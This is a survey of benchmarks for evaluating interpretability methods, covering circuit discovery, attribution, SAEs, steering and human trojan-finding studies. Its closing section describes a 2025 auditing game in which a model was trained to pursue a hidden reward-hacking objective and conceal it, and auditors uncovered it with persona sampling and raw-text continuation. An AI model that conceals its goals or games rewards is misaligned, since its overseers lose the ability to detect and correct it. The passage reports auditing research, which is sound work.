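Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the circuits in their networks will not give faithful results in leading language models. This is reasonable, because the networks are tiny and each performs a single task. But a method can also fail because of how researchers built the test, as ACDC did on the compiled "x" network. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, perhaps because they kept training each network until it passed every check. The small gradients may have put EAP at a disadvantage it would not have on ordinary networks. Before blaming the method, researchers can check whether another method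 succeeds on the same network with the same key.

A method that succeeds on a planted network may not succeed on an ordinary one. In a planted network, every component is meant to be either part of the circuit or idle, whereas GPT-2 Small has backup heads, heads that make the right answer less likely, and components that serve many tasks. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also notes concerns that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers.

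Researchers continue to use planted circuits because they have few alternatives. Tan, Maynard and colleagues write in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) that they know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real transformers. They trained a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input, on some networks with planted circuits, then had it predict which connections belonged to the circuits in others. To get more examples, they tried to plant circuits from another 30 programs, but only eight of the resulting networks passed their check.

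On 16 held-out cases, the predictor had a median area under the ROC curve of 0.946. The median fell only to 0.926 when Tan and colleagues removed the links that let the predictor combine information from neighbouring connections, so most of its success did not depend on the structure of the graph. Another method, fitted separately to each network, reached 0.950. Because every example came from the same training procedure, the predictor may also have learned to recognise signs of that procedure that would be absent from an ordinary network. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to planted circuits.

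### Describing functions built for the purpose

After finding a component, a researcher still has to describe what it does. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) tested this step on more than 2,000 functions whose behaviour they had chosen. Some do arithmetic and some rearrange the letters of a word. Others imitate parts of a language model, for example by scoring how closely a word relates to road transport or by naming a country's capital. Some functions have a local exception, such as returning "undefined" for every country in South America.

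An AI agent could run each function on inputs of its choice but could not see how the function worked. For functions on numbers and strings, the agent wrote code to imitate the function, and the researchers compared the two on test inputs. They scored verbal descriptions by giving each one to another language model with three input-output examples, only one of which came from the right function. The model had to pick the example that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

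The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its code was right for 23% of the string functions, but its verbal descriptions of them scored 82%. A vague description can pass the verbal test if it fits the right example better than the two wrong ones.

The agent also tended to get the overall behaviour right but miss the details. In one case, a function's output dropped from 9.7 to 0.7 as the input rose. The agent measured an output of 8.05 at an input of 5, but reported that the output was 0.7 for all positive inputs.

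The agent was also weak at choosing informative inputs. When it had to identify a topic such as road transport, it succeeded 56% of the time on its own and 89% when it started with ten words, two of them related to the topic. GPT-4 also scored 89% when it saw the outputs for those words but could not run experiments.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these success rates are weak evidence of how well current agents would do. The difference between the two ways of marking string functions is a problem for testing any agent. FIND also tests only whether an agent can work out what a function does from its inputs and outputs, so a good score would not show that the agent could explain how a network computes the function.

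### Measuring each input's true contribution

Attribution methods, which score the parts of an input, can be tested against either the rule that generated the data or the rule the network learned. Suppose that a bird's beak determines its species in an artificial dataset, but the network has learned to rely on the tail. A benchmark based on the rule that generated the data would penalise a heatmap for highlighting the tail, even though the heatmap correctly shows what the network uses.

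Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, use the second key. They build on FunnyBirds, an earlier set of artificial bird images with separate parts. They remove one part at a time and define its true contribution as

g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

where f is the network's score for a species and x is the image. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the beak disappears, the beak's contribution is 0.6. In a photograph, cutting out the beak would leave an image unlike anything the network had seen. The FunnyBirds training data include birds with missing parts, so the network is used to them. The network does not have to be accurate either, because the key describes what it does, including its mistakes.

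The researchers applied this approach to silhouettes of the birds and to time series that trace the silhouettes' outlines. They also used tables with three numerical columns, where they lowered one number by 0.01 instead of removing it. They measured similarity as the overlap between a method's distribution of importance and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The average scores were:

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
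|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (regions) | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP (windows) | – | 0.424 | – |

No method did well on every kind of data, and the ranking depended on the measure. LIME had the lowest similarity on silhouettes but the highest score (0.93) on a variant of ROC area. Gradient scored 0.50 on that measure, no better than chance. LIME divides an image into regions before scoring them, which helps it separate the bird from the background even when it misjudges the importance of individual parts.

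Gradient's near-perfect score on tables is partly due to how Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined an input's true contribution, which is the change in the output when that input is lowered by 0.01. Gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input changes, which is almost the same thing. Integrated Gradients may score lower because it compares the input with a baseline of zero instead.

Removing one part at a time also misses redundancy. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the network to recognise a bird, removing only one of them changes nothing, so both get a true contribution of zero. These values correctly describe the effect of each removal, but a heatmap that highlighted both parts could reasonably be considered correct too.

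### Published explanations as the answer key

Researchers who build agents to explain circuits in real models don't know the true mechanism, so they often judge the agents' explanations against published ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, examined this practice using six published circuit analyses, including those of the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M.

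The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components, so it did not have to find the circuit. For each component, it proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments such as patching or checking where a head attends, and revised the hypotheses until it settled on a description. Claude then grouped components with similar roles. In a simpler system used for comparison, Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote a description in one pass.

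GPT-5 matched each description to one of the roles in the original paper. Haklay and colleagues counted how often these matches were correct, for single components and for groups, and also measured how well the groups agreed with the paper's. Both systems did fairly well, though neither consistently matched the human explanations. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per component but did only about as well as the one-pass system.

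Some of the disagreements cast doubt on the answer key. An earlier study had labelled one head in Pythia 160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of them. An agent that reported this inconsistency could lose marks even though its answer was more accurate than the earlier study's.

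Scoring only the final description also gives no credit for good experiments. For instance, the agent tested whether a head in the indirect object circuit still performed its function when the sentence was about companies instead of people. The one-pass system could not run such a test, but its descriptions received similar scores.

The models could also recall some of the answers. Without running experiments or searching the web, Claude could list the heads in GPT-2 Small's indirect object circuit and their functions. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering the circuit too. A reader of Claude's analysis would probably not have noticed that it could recall the circuit, because it did not mention recognising the task and most of its descriptions did not use the paper's terms. On the task about items in boxes, Claude said it did not know the published findings but still guessed an algorithm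 much like the published one.

To test whether Claude was only reciting from memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled versions. Accuracy on the indirect object task fell substantially once scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so Claude was using the evidence to some extent. With less scrambling, accuracy barely changed, possibly because Claude was relying on memory or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise. Testing on a newly planted circuit would rule out memory, but Claude could still guess correctly if the task were of a familiar kind.

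Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. For every pair of heads in a circuit, they swapped the weights that determine where each head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it copies. They used the average change in the output as the distance between the two heads. They then gave each grouping a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads are closer to others in their own group than to those in other groups.

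For the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small, the published grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. Across repeated runs, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree better with the published ones in four of the five tasks tested. In the fifth, the Pythia version of the indirect object task, score and agreement were almost unrelated. The check applies only to the grouping, so an agent could sort the heads correctly and still describe every group wrongly.

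## Benchmarks that compare methods on trained language models

Researchers know the correct mechanism when they plant a circuit in a network, but these networks are small and artificial. The mechanisms of ordinary language models are not known in advance, so researchers compare methods by testing them on the same models and inputs and scoring them the same way. The resulting ranking can show that one method is better than another at a defined task, but even the best method's explanation may be far from the model's actual mechanism.

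The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has two tracks. In the circuit localization track, methods must find the components and connections that a model uses for a task. In the causal variable localization track, they must find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried digit in an addition.

### MIB's tasks, models and test sets

Mueller and colleagues chose two tasks that interpretability researchers had already studied heavily, indirect object identification and arithmetic, and two they had studied less. One of the less-studied tasks is a set of multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. The prompt contains the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so a model needs no outside knowledge and only has to pick the right letter. The other is ARC, a set of school science questions with an Easy and a Challenge version.

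The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark focuses on pairing each model with tasks on which it answers at least 75% of the questions correctly. GPT-2 Small therefore appears only in the indirect object task, while Llama appears in every task. The circuit track has 12 combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction separately.

Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, which are altered prompts that supply the replacement activations. For a subtraction problem, the altered prompt has different numbers, and for a science question it can have different answer symbols. Everyone patches from the same altered prompts, so nobody can gain an advantage by choosing easier ones.

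Each task has training data, validation data for adjusting a method, and two test sets, one public and one private. Researchers cannot see the private set, so they upload their circuits to a leaderboard that scores them. For the indirect-object task, the private set uses new names and objects. That task has 10,000 training prompts and 1,000 prompts in each test set, while the colour questions have only 110 for training and 50 in each test set.

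### Scoring circuits of every size

Most search methods rank parts of the model and leave the researcher to choose how many to keep. MIB therefore tests nine circuits from each ranking, which keep between 0.1% and 50% of the connections, and plots faithfulness against size. It counts a circuit made of whole components as containing all their outgoing connections, so that it can be compared with a circuit made of individual connections.

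Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1. A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. Suppose two methods produce these curves, with straight lines between the points:

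| Share of connections kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

For method A, the four strips under the curve have areas of 0.03, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.50, so its CPR is 0.91. The curve stays at 1 after the first two strips, so its CMD is 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.09. For method B, the CPR is 0.03 + 0.08 + 0.36 + 0.60 = 1.07 and the CMD is 0.07 + 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.25. B scores better on CPR because its larger circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does, while A scores better on CMD because its circuits behave more like the model. When a curve never rises above 1, CPR and CMD add up to 1 and carry the same information.

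Circuit size is on a linear scale, so half of each score comes from circuits with more than 50% of the connections. This helps a random ranking, whose circuits typically do nothing useful until they contain about half the model. Faithfulness then has to rise to 1, because the full model is the last point on the curve. That rise alone gives a random ranking a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75.

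### What the circuit track found

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports CMD scores on the private test sets. The table shows some of these scores for a random ranking and for four versions of attribution patching, the gradient-based search that includes EAP and EAP-IG. "IG" stands for integrated gradients, which averages gradients over steps between the altered prompt and the original. One EAP-IG version changes the input in steps, and the other changes the activations.

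| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Colour questions, Llama | ARC Easy, Llama | ARC Challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| EAP, altered prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
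| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

All four are far better than random. On indirect objects and arithmetic, the best methods score so close to 0 that there is little room to improve on this measure. Replacing activations with those from altered prompts usually works better than replacing them with averages, most clearly for GPT-2 Small.

Mueller and colleagues report that integrated gradients outperform plain attribution patching. With altered prompts, the version of integrated gradients that moves the input had a higher CPR than plain attribution patching in all 11 columns of the private results, which average addition and subtraction. The version that moves the activations had a higher CPR in seven columns and a lower one in four. On CMD, the version that moves the input was better in four columns, equal in four and worse in three. They also found that circuits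 made of single connections outperform circuits made of whole components. In seven of the 11 columns, plain attribution patching of whole components had a CPR between 0.26 and 0.30, about the same as a random ranking.

Attribution patching only approximates exact patching of each connection, but one form of it, EAP-IG with inputs, had the higher CPR in two of the three combinations of model and task with results for exact patching. Exact patching takes so much compute that the results cover no other combinations. It did better than EAP-IG with inputs on indirect objects in GPT-2 Small (2.30 compared with 1.85), but worse in Qwen on both indirect objects (1.21 compared with 1.63) and colour questions (0.85 compared with 1.16).

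One reason is that an exact measurement of one part at a time can still give the wrong ranking for a group. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, illustrate this with the indirect object circuit. When they patched the Name Mover Heads and let everything else respond, the effect was 0.14, because the Backup Name Mover Heads took over. The effect for the backups was 0.74. When they also kept later components from compensating, by holding them at their original values in some of the tests, the effect was 1.16 for the Name Movers and 0.60 for the backups. The first measurement would therefore rank the backups above the heads that normally perform the task.

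Gradient methods have continued to improve. In their study of neurons, Arora and colleagues tested RelP, which changes how gradients pass through parts of the transformer. On Llama, RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two.

A circuit can have a CMD near 0 and still differ from the model on many individual prompts, because faithfulness uses the average logit difference. If a model is slightly wrong on one prompt in a hundred, a circuit that gets that prompt right but otherwise matches the model has almost the same average. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether circuits give the same answer as the model, separately for the model's correct answers and its errors. On ARC Challenge, a Gemma circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and 54.4% of the errors. Errors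 were common in the circuit search, making up 38% of the training examples.

Part of the difference arises because models tend to make errors on close calls, where a small change in logits can change the answer. On ARC Challenge in Llama, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers, but only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close as the errors, and 54.9% of the errors. Gemma still had gaps of 15 to 21 points on ARC Easy after adjusting for closeness, so close calls do not explain the whole difference. The published indirect object circuit, which is not from MIB's searches, reproduced about 14% of GPT-2 Small's errors. Adding heads at 63 positions raised this to 75% and lowered the share of correct answers reproduced by less than half a point, so at least some of the errors came from components that the circuit had left out.

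### Finding a single variable

The second track starts from an algorithm the model might follow. To add 17 and 25, for example, a person adds 7 and 5, writes down the 2 and carries the 1. The tens then give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If someone replaced the carry in the first problem with the carry from the second, the tens would give 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the answer would be 32.

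Suppose a researcher claims that certain features in a language model encode the carry in addition. She runs the model on "17 + 25" but patches those features with their values from "30 + 47", which has no carry. If the claim is right, the model should output 32, which is 17 + 25 without the carried ten. If it outputs 42, the patch had no effect on the answer, and if it outputs 77, the patch changed much more than the carry. The method's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such input pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

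An entry consists of a place in the model, a reversible transformation of the activation there, and a choice of features in the transformed space. The reference methods differ in how much they learn from labelled pairs. DAS uses them to learn the directions themselves. Masking methods use them only to select from an existing set of features, which may be the plain dimensions of the activation (which MIB calls neurons), its principal components or the features of an SAE. The simplest baseline patches the whole activation. For Llama, the average IIA across layers, with the best layer in brackets, was:

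| Method | Continent of a city | Language of a city | Carry | Position of the right option | Answer letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 63 (70) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) |
| Mask over neurons | 68 (80) | 58 (64) | 47 (58) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) |
| Mask over principal components | 62 (74) | 53 (57) | 37 (56) | 53 (74) | 65 (99) |
| Mask over SAE features | 64 (72) | 55 (57) | 38 (55) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) |
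| Whole activation | 53 (62) | 47 (57) | 35 (45) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) |

DAS did best on average for every variable in the table. SAE features did worse than neurons on all 12 averages where the results include both. At the best layer, SAE features did better in three cases, all in Gemma and each by one point. The comparison is fair to SAEs in one respect, because both masking methods used the same labels for selection. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, whereas using neurons requires no extra training, so even a tie would have been disappointing.

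A high score at the best layer does not always require a good method. Patching the whole activation changed the answer letter correctly 100% of the time in one of Llama's layers, presumably because nothing else there still affected the answer. Low scores are also ambiguous. No method exceeded 44% on the carry variable in Gemma, either because all of them missed it or because Gemma does not add by carrying a digit in this way.

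IIA also depends on how many of the pairs should change the answer. A method that does nothing is right on every pair where the answer should stay the same. *PLOT* (2026) criticises earlier work, including MIB, for mixing the two kinds of pair, and reports separate scores for them. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) measured IIA on MIB's two variables for the indirect-object task, where MIB itself measures the error in predicted logit differences. Doing nothing scored 33.3% on the position of the repeated name and 100% on its identity, because changing only the identity should not change the answer. On the position variable, DAS scored 79.0%, patching the whole output of the same heads scored 77.2%, and a random set of directions scored 40.5%. Nearly all of DAS's success on that variable came from knowing which heads to patch, which Wang and colleagues had already worked out.

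CausalGym, which Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts released in 2024, ranks seven methods on 29 linguistic tasks by how far a patch shifts the odds from one answer to another. Unlike IIA, which cannot exceed 100%, this score has no upper limit. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared the published scores with the effect of patching the whole activation. The typical DAS score was two to three times as large as that effect, although DAS patches only part of the activation. CausalGym's released code also passed two token positions in the wrong order, which affected 19 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole activation in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. DAS is trained to produce a large effect, so a large effect is weak evidence that it has found what the model uses. Patching Makelov and colleagues' misleading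 direction in GPT-2 Small also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

### The 2025 shared task and the current leaderboard

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two methods in the other track. Many results are missing, possibly because the teams lacked the memory or computing time for the larger models.

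In one circuit entry, Nikankin and colleagues changed how connections are selected. They repeated the scoring on resampled training data and discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples. They also reserved a share of the circuit for connections with positive effects and used an optimisation program to assemble the rest. In another entry, Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of several search methods.

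Arad and colleagues describe the gains as notable, which is true for CPR. The averaging entry scored 2.43 on indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. On CMD, no entry beat the best reference method by more than 0.01 on any combination. Nikankin and colleagues' method scored 0.45 on Llama's colour questions, where plain attribution patching with altered prompts scored 0.09. The test had 50 questions, so that result is somewhat uncertain, but it does not suggest a general improvement.

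The gains in the second track were larger. Both entries added a non-linear step to the training of DAS. For Llama, the simpler one raised average IIA from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. It did not help with the carry (53%, compared with 54% for DAS). The more elaborate one did about as well. Arad and colleagues call for further checks that the model really contains the features, since flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm.

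*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) introduced MAttr, the method that ranked first on the circuit leaderboard by September 2026. MAttr learns a score for each part of the model. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-scoring parts, patches the rest, and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. One training run therefore produces a ranking that works for circuits of all sizes. MAttr averaged 5.6 on the private test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

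A CPR of 5.6 is possible only if many of the circuits overshoot, because circuits that never exceed the model's own logit difference cannot score above 1. MAttr was trained to make the circuit's logit difference large, which raises its CPR. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate the score. They therefore also measured how often a circuit produces the right answer, with extra weight on small circuits. On that measure, MAttr did better than integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly worse for others.

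Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored MAttr's released circuits on the public test set and compared them with their own method, which looks for components that matter when patched together. Across the 12 combinations, the average CMD was about 0.24 for their method and 0.92 for MAttr (reported as sums of 1 − CMD, 9.1 and 1.0). Random circuits score about 0.7, so by this measure MAttr's circuits were less like the model than random ones. The test used circuits made of whole components, whereas MAttr's winning leaderboard entry uses single connections, so its CMD may be different. MAttr's small circuits were good, and its average curve rose earlier than the other method's, but its first place on the leaderboard doesn't justify treating its circuits as the best explanations available.

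### Benchmarks for features

The city variables in MIB come from RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang, Wu and colleagues published in 2024. RAVEL tests whether a method can change one attribute of a thing without changing the others. Suppose a researcher takes the features thought to encode Lima's country and replaces their values with those for Cairo. The model should then answer "Egypt" when asked for the country but still answer "Spanish" when asked for the language. The original benchmark scores these two requirements separately and averages them, which penalises methods that change everything or nothing. Besides cities, RAVEL covers people, objects, verbs and occupations. On Llama 2 7B, the best method was a version of DAS trained on several attributes at once.

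DAS remains hard to beat on this task. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* introduced a method that beat nearly all other published methods on RAVEL but scored below DAS in all six combinations of model and attribute. SAEs did poorly, but at least one other method that learns features without labels did better. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activations into regions, each with its own local directions of variation. On RAVEL and the colour questions, it beat the other unsupervised methods and often came close to the supervised ones. Those results are for MIB's validation data, so a test on unseen data would be more convincing.

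*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with each other. Most earlier papers that proposed a new kind of SAE judged it by how well it reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of various designs and sizes on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, and scored them on eight measures. These include reconstruction, the quality of automatic labels, RAVEL, and how well an SAE can be used to remove unwanted knowledge from a model or to detect a concept with only a few features.

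Another measure concerns feature absorption. An SAE might have a feature for words that begin with L that doesn't respond to "lion" because a separate "lion" feature already covers that word. Someone who used the first feature to find words beginning with L would miss some of them without knowing why. A further test starts with a classifier that has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender, and measures how much the classifier improves when researchers switch off a few gender-related features.

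Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better scores on the practical measures. Matryoshka SAEs, the clearest example, reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but separated concepts much better, and their advantage grew with the size of the SAE. Their training requires a small group of features to reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on, which discourages specific features from absorbing general ones. *SAEBench* is better suited to choosing between SAEs than to deciding whether to use one. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, for instance, random directions did nearly as well as trained features at detecting a concept.

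### Steering and detecting concepts

*AxBench* (Zhengxuan Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with other methods for the same tasks, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, the researchers took 500 concepts from the labels of publicly available SAE features, so every concept should have had a matching feature. A language model then wrote texts with and without each concept to train the supervised methods.

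In the detection test, a method has to tell texts that contain the concept from texts that do not. In the steering test, it has to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so a model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores 0. An answer that scores 2 for the concept and 1 for the other two gets 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2.

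| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained for both tests) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature, chosen with training texts | 0.92 | 0.16 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It takes a few lines of code, and it beat the SAE on both tests. Asking the model to include the concept was by far the best way to steer it.

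Using training texts instead of labels to choose the feature raised the SAE's detection score from 0.70 to 0.92, so most of the shortfall in detection came from labels that did not match their features. This agrees with what Ronge and colleagues found for coffee. The detection test is also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.91. A score above 0.9 is therefore little evidence that a method detects anything beyond the text's vocabulary. In steering, choosing the feature with training texts did not help.

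A later paper, *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), argues that researchers had been choosing features by what activates them and should instead choose them by their effect on the output. The two often differ. For example, a feature might respond to text about the sea but have almost no influence on whether the model writes about the sea. Discarding features with little effect on the output raised steering scores by a factor of two to three, which made SAEs competitive with supervised methods. The low SAE score in *AxBench* was therefore partly due to how the features were selected. However, tripling that score of 0.17 would still give only about 0.5, well below the score for prompting.

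Steering can still be useful where prompting performs better, for example when a user might persuade the model to ignore its instructions. *AxBench* tests the methods on ordinary instructions, so it doesn't show how they compare when a user tries this.

### SAEs and simple probes

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of them might need less training data than an ordinary probe, or perform better when the data are poor. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, under ordinary conditions and four difficult ones: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

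SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but with 113 datasets and several methods, some wins will occur by chance. The researchers therefore tested whether someone who picks the method that does best on validation data would get better test results by adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods. In general, adding them did not improve the results. Simple methods without SAEs also achieved similar results in uses where SAEs had seemed promising, such as finding mislabelled examples and spotting misleading correlations in a dataset.

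In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported a related failure in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The researchers trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on requests from other sources, including jailbreaks. They hoped SAE features would generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, which can rely on accidental details of the training data. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new sources. Single SAE features did poorly, and probes on about 20 features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on new data. Retraining the SAE on conversations closed about half the gap. The team lowered the priority of its basic SAE research but did not conclude that SAEs were useless.

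Both studies used particular SAEs, so a better design could still change the result. But better SAEs would not remove the ordinary probe's advantage, because the probe can use everything in the activation, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it learns its direction from examples of the exact concept being tested.

### Known and unknown concepts

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs on the grounds that they produce a list of features before anyone names a concept. In the probing studies, RAVEL and *AxBench*, researchers already know which concepts they are looking for and can supply examples. A probe is an obvious choice for detecting a known concern such as harmful intent, but it doesn't help someone find out what else the model represents, because nobody can label examples of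 a concept they have not thought of.

The distinction fits most of the negative results, but not all of them. Researchers who searched for mislabelled examples and misleading correlations did not know in advance what they would find, and simple methods also succeeded at that task. The defence also needs positive evidence, because a method that fails at known concepts may be no better at unknown ones.

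*HypotheSAEs* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs to propose what distinguishes two sets of texts, such as headlines that attract many clicks and headlines that attract few. On artificial datasets where the researchers knew the right answers, it recovered them more accurately than competing methods, including ones that ask a language model to suggest differences. On real datasets, it found about twice as many statistically significant patterns. The SAEs analysed numerical summaries of texts, and the discoveries were about the texts. The study did not test whether an SAE can reveal an unsuspected concept that a language model relies on. A benchmark for that would have to hide the concept from the people using the SAE.

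## Tests of whether an explanation helps someone find or predict something

Faithfulness and IIA compare an explanation with the model. Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps the person or AI agent using it. They give participants a model with a hidden property, such as a planted fault or a secret rule, and ask them to find the property or predict the model's answers. Only some participants get an interpretability tool, and the difference in success between the two groups shows how much the tool helps.

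If 40 of 100 people find a fault without a tool and 55 of another 100 find it with one, the estimated gain is 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 points, so even groups of this size give only a rough estimate. The comparison is fair only if both groups have the same time and opportunity to query the model.

### Tests with people

Early studies tested whether heatmaps and similar explanations helped people predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020) and Nguyen and colleagues (2021) ran such tests, though few explainable AI papers involve people. Predictions can be marked right or wrong, so researchers don't have to rely on whether participants liked the explanation. However, the explanation may give the answer away. A heatmap that highlights a dog's face suggests that the model answered "dog", even to someone who has learned nothing about how the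 model works.

Stephen Casper, who had criticised the use of selected examples, later took part in a larger test, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023). The paper reports that heatmap methods had often struggled to beat trivial baselines in earlier evaluations. In one task from Nguyen and colleagues' study, heatmaps were less useful than examples from the data.

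Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a fault that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a certain trigger appears. Four of the triggers were small patches, four were visual styles and four were ordinary objects. A smiley emoji pasted into a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time, and a fork made it answer "cicada" 31% of the time.

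Casper and colleagues first gave 16 heatmap methods images that already contained a patch, so the methods only had to highlight it. Most did little or no better than an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network. Someone looking for an unknown fault would not have such images. Feature synthesis methods avoid this problem by generating images that push the network towards a chosen answer, and the researchers tested nine of them with 1,000 people. Nine groups of 100 people each saw images from a different method, and a tenth group saw images from all nine. For each trojan, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

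The best methods did much better than guessing, but none led people to the right trigger more than half the time. None generally worked for visual styles. The group that saw all the images did best, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The test made the task easier for the tools because the methods were given the wrong answer to aim for, and participants were given a short list that always included the right trigger. Casper and colleagues add that trojans tend to create unusually strong links between trigger and answer, so ordinary faults may be harder to find.

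### The 2025 auditing game

Someone auditing a language model usually has no list of possible answers to choose from. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective involved reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

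Some of the techniques from that work need no access to activations. In persona sampling, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else. Another technique removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text.

The game showed that people can find a concealed objective without knowing it in advance. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, so the result gives only a vague idea of how often people would succeed. The game also tested whole investigations, so the success rate does not show what any single tool contributed. Researchers cannot rerun the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

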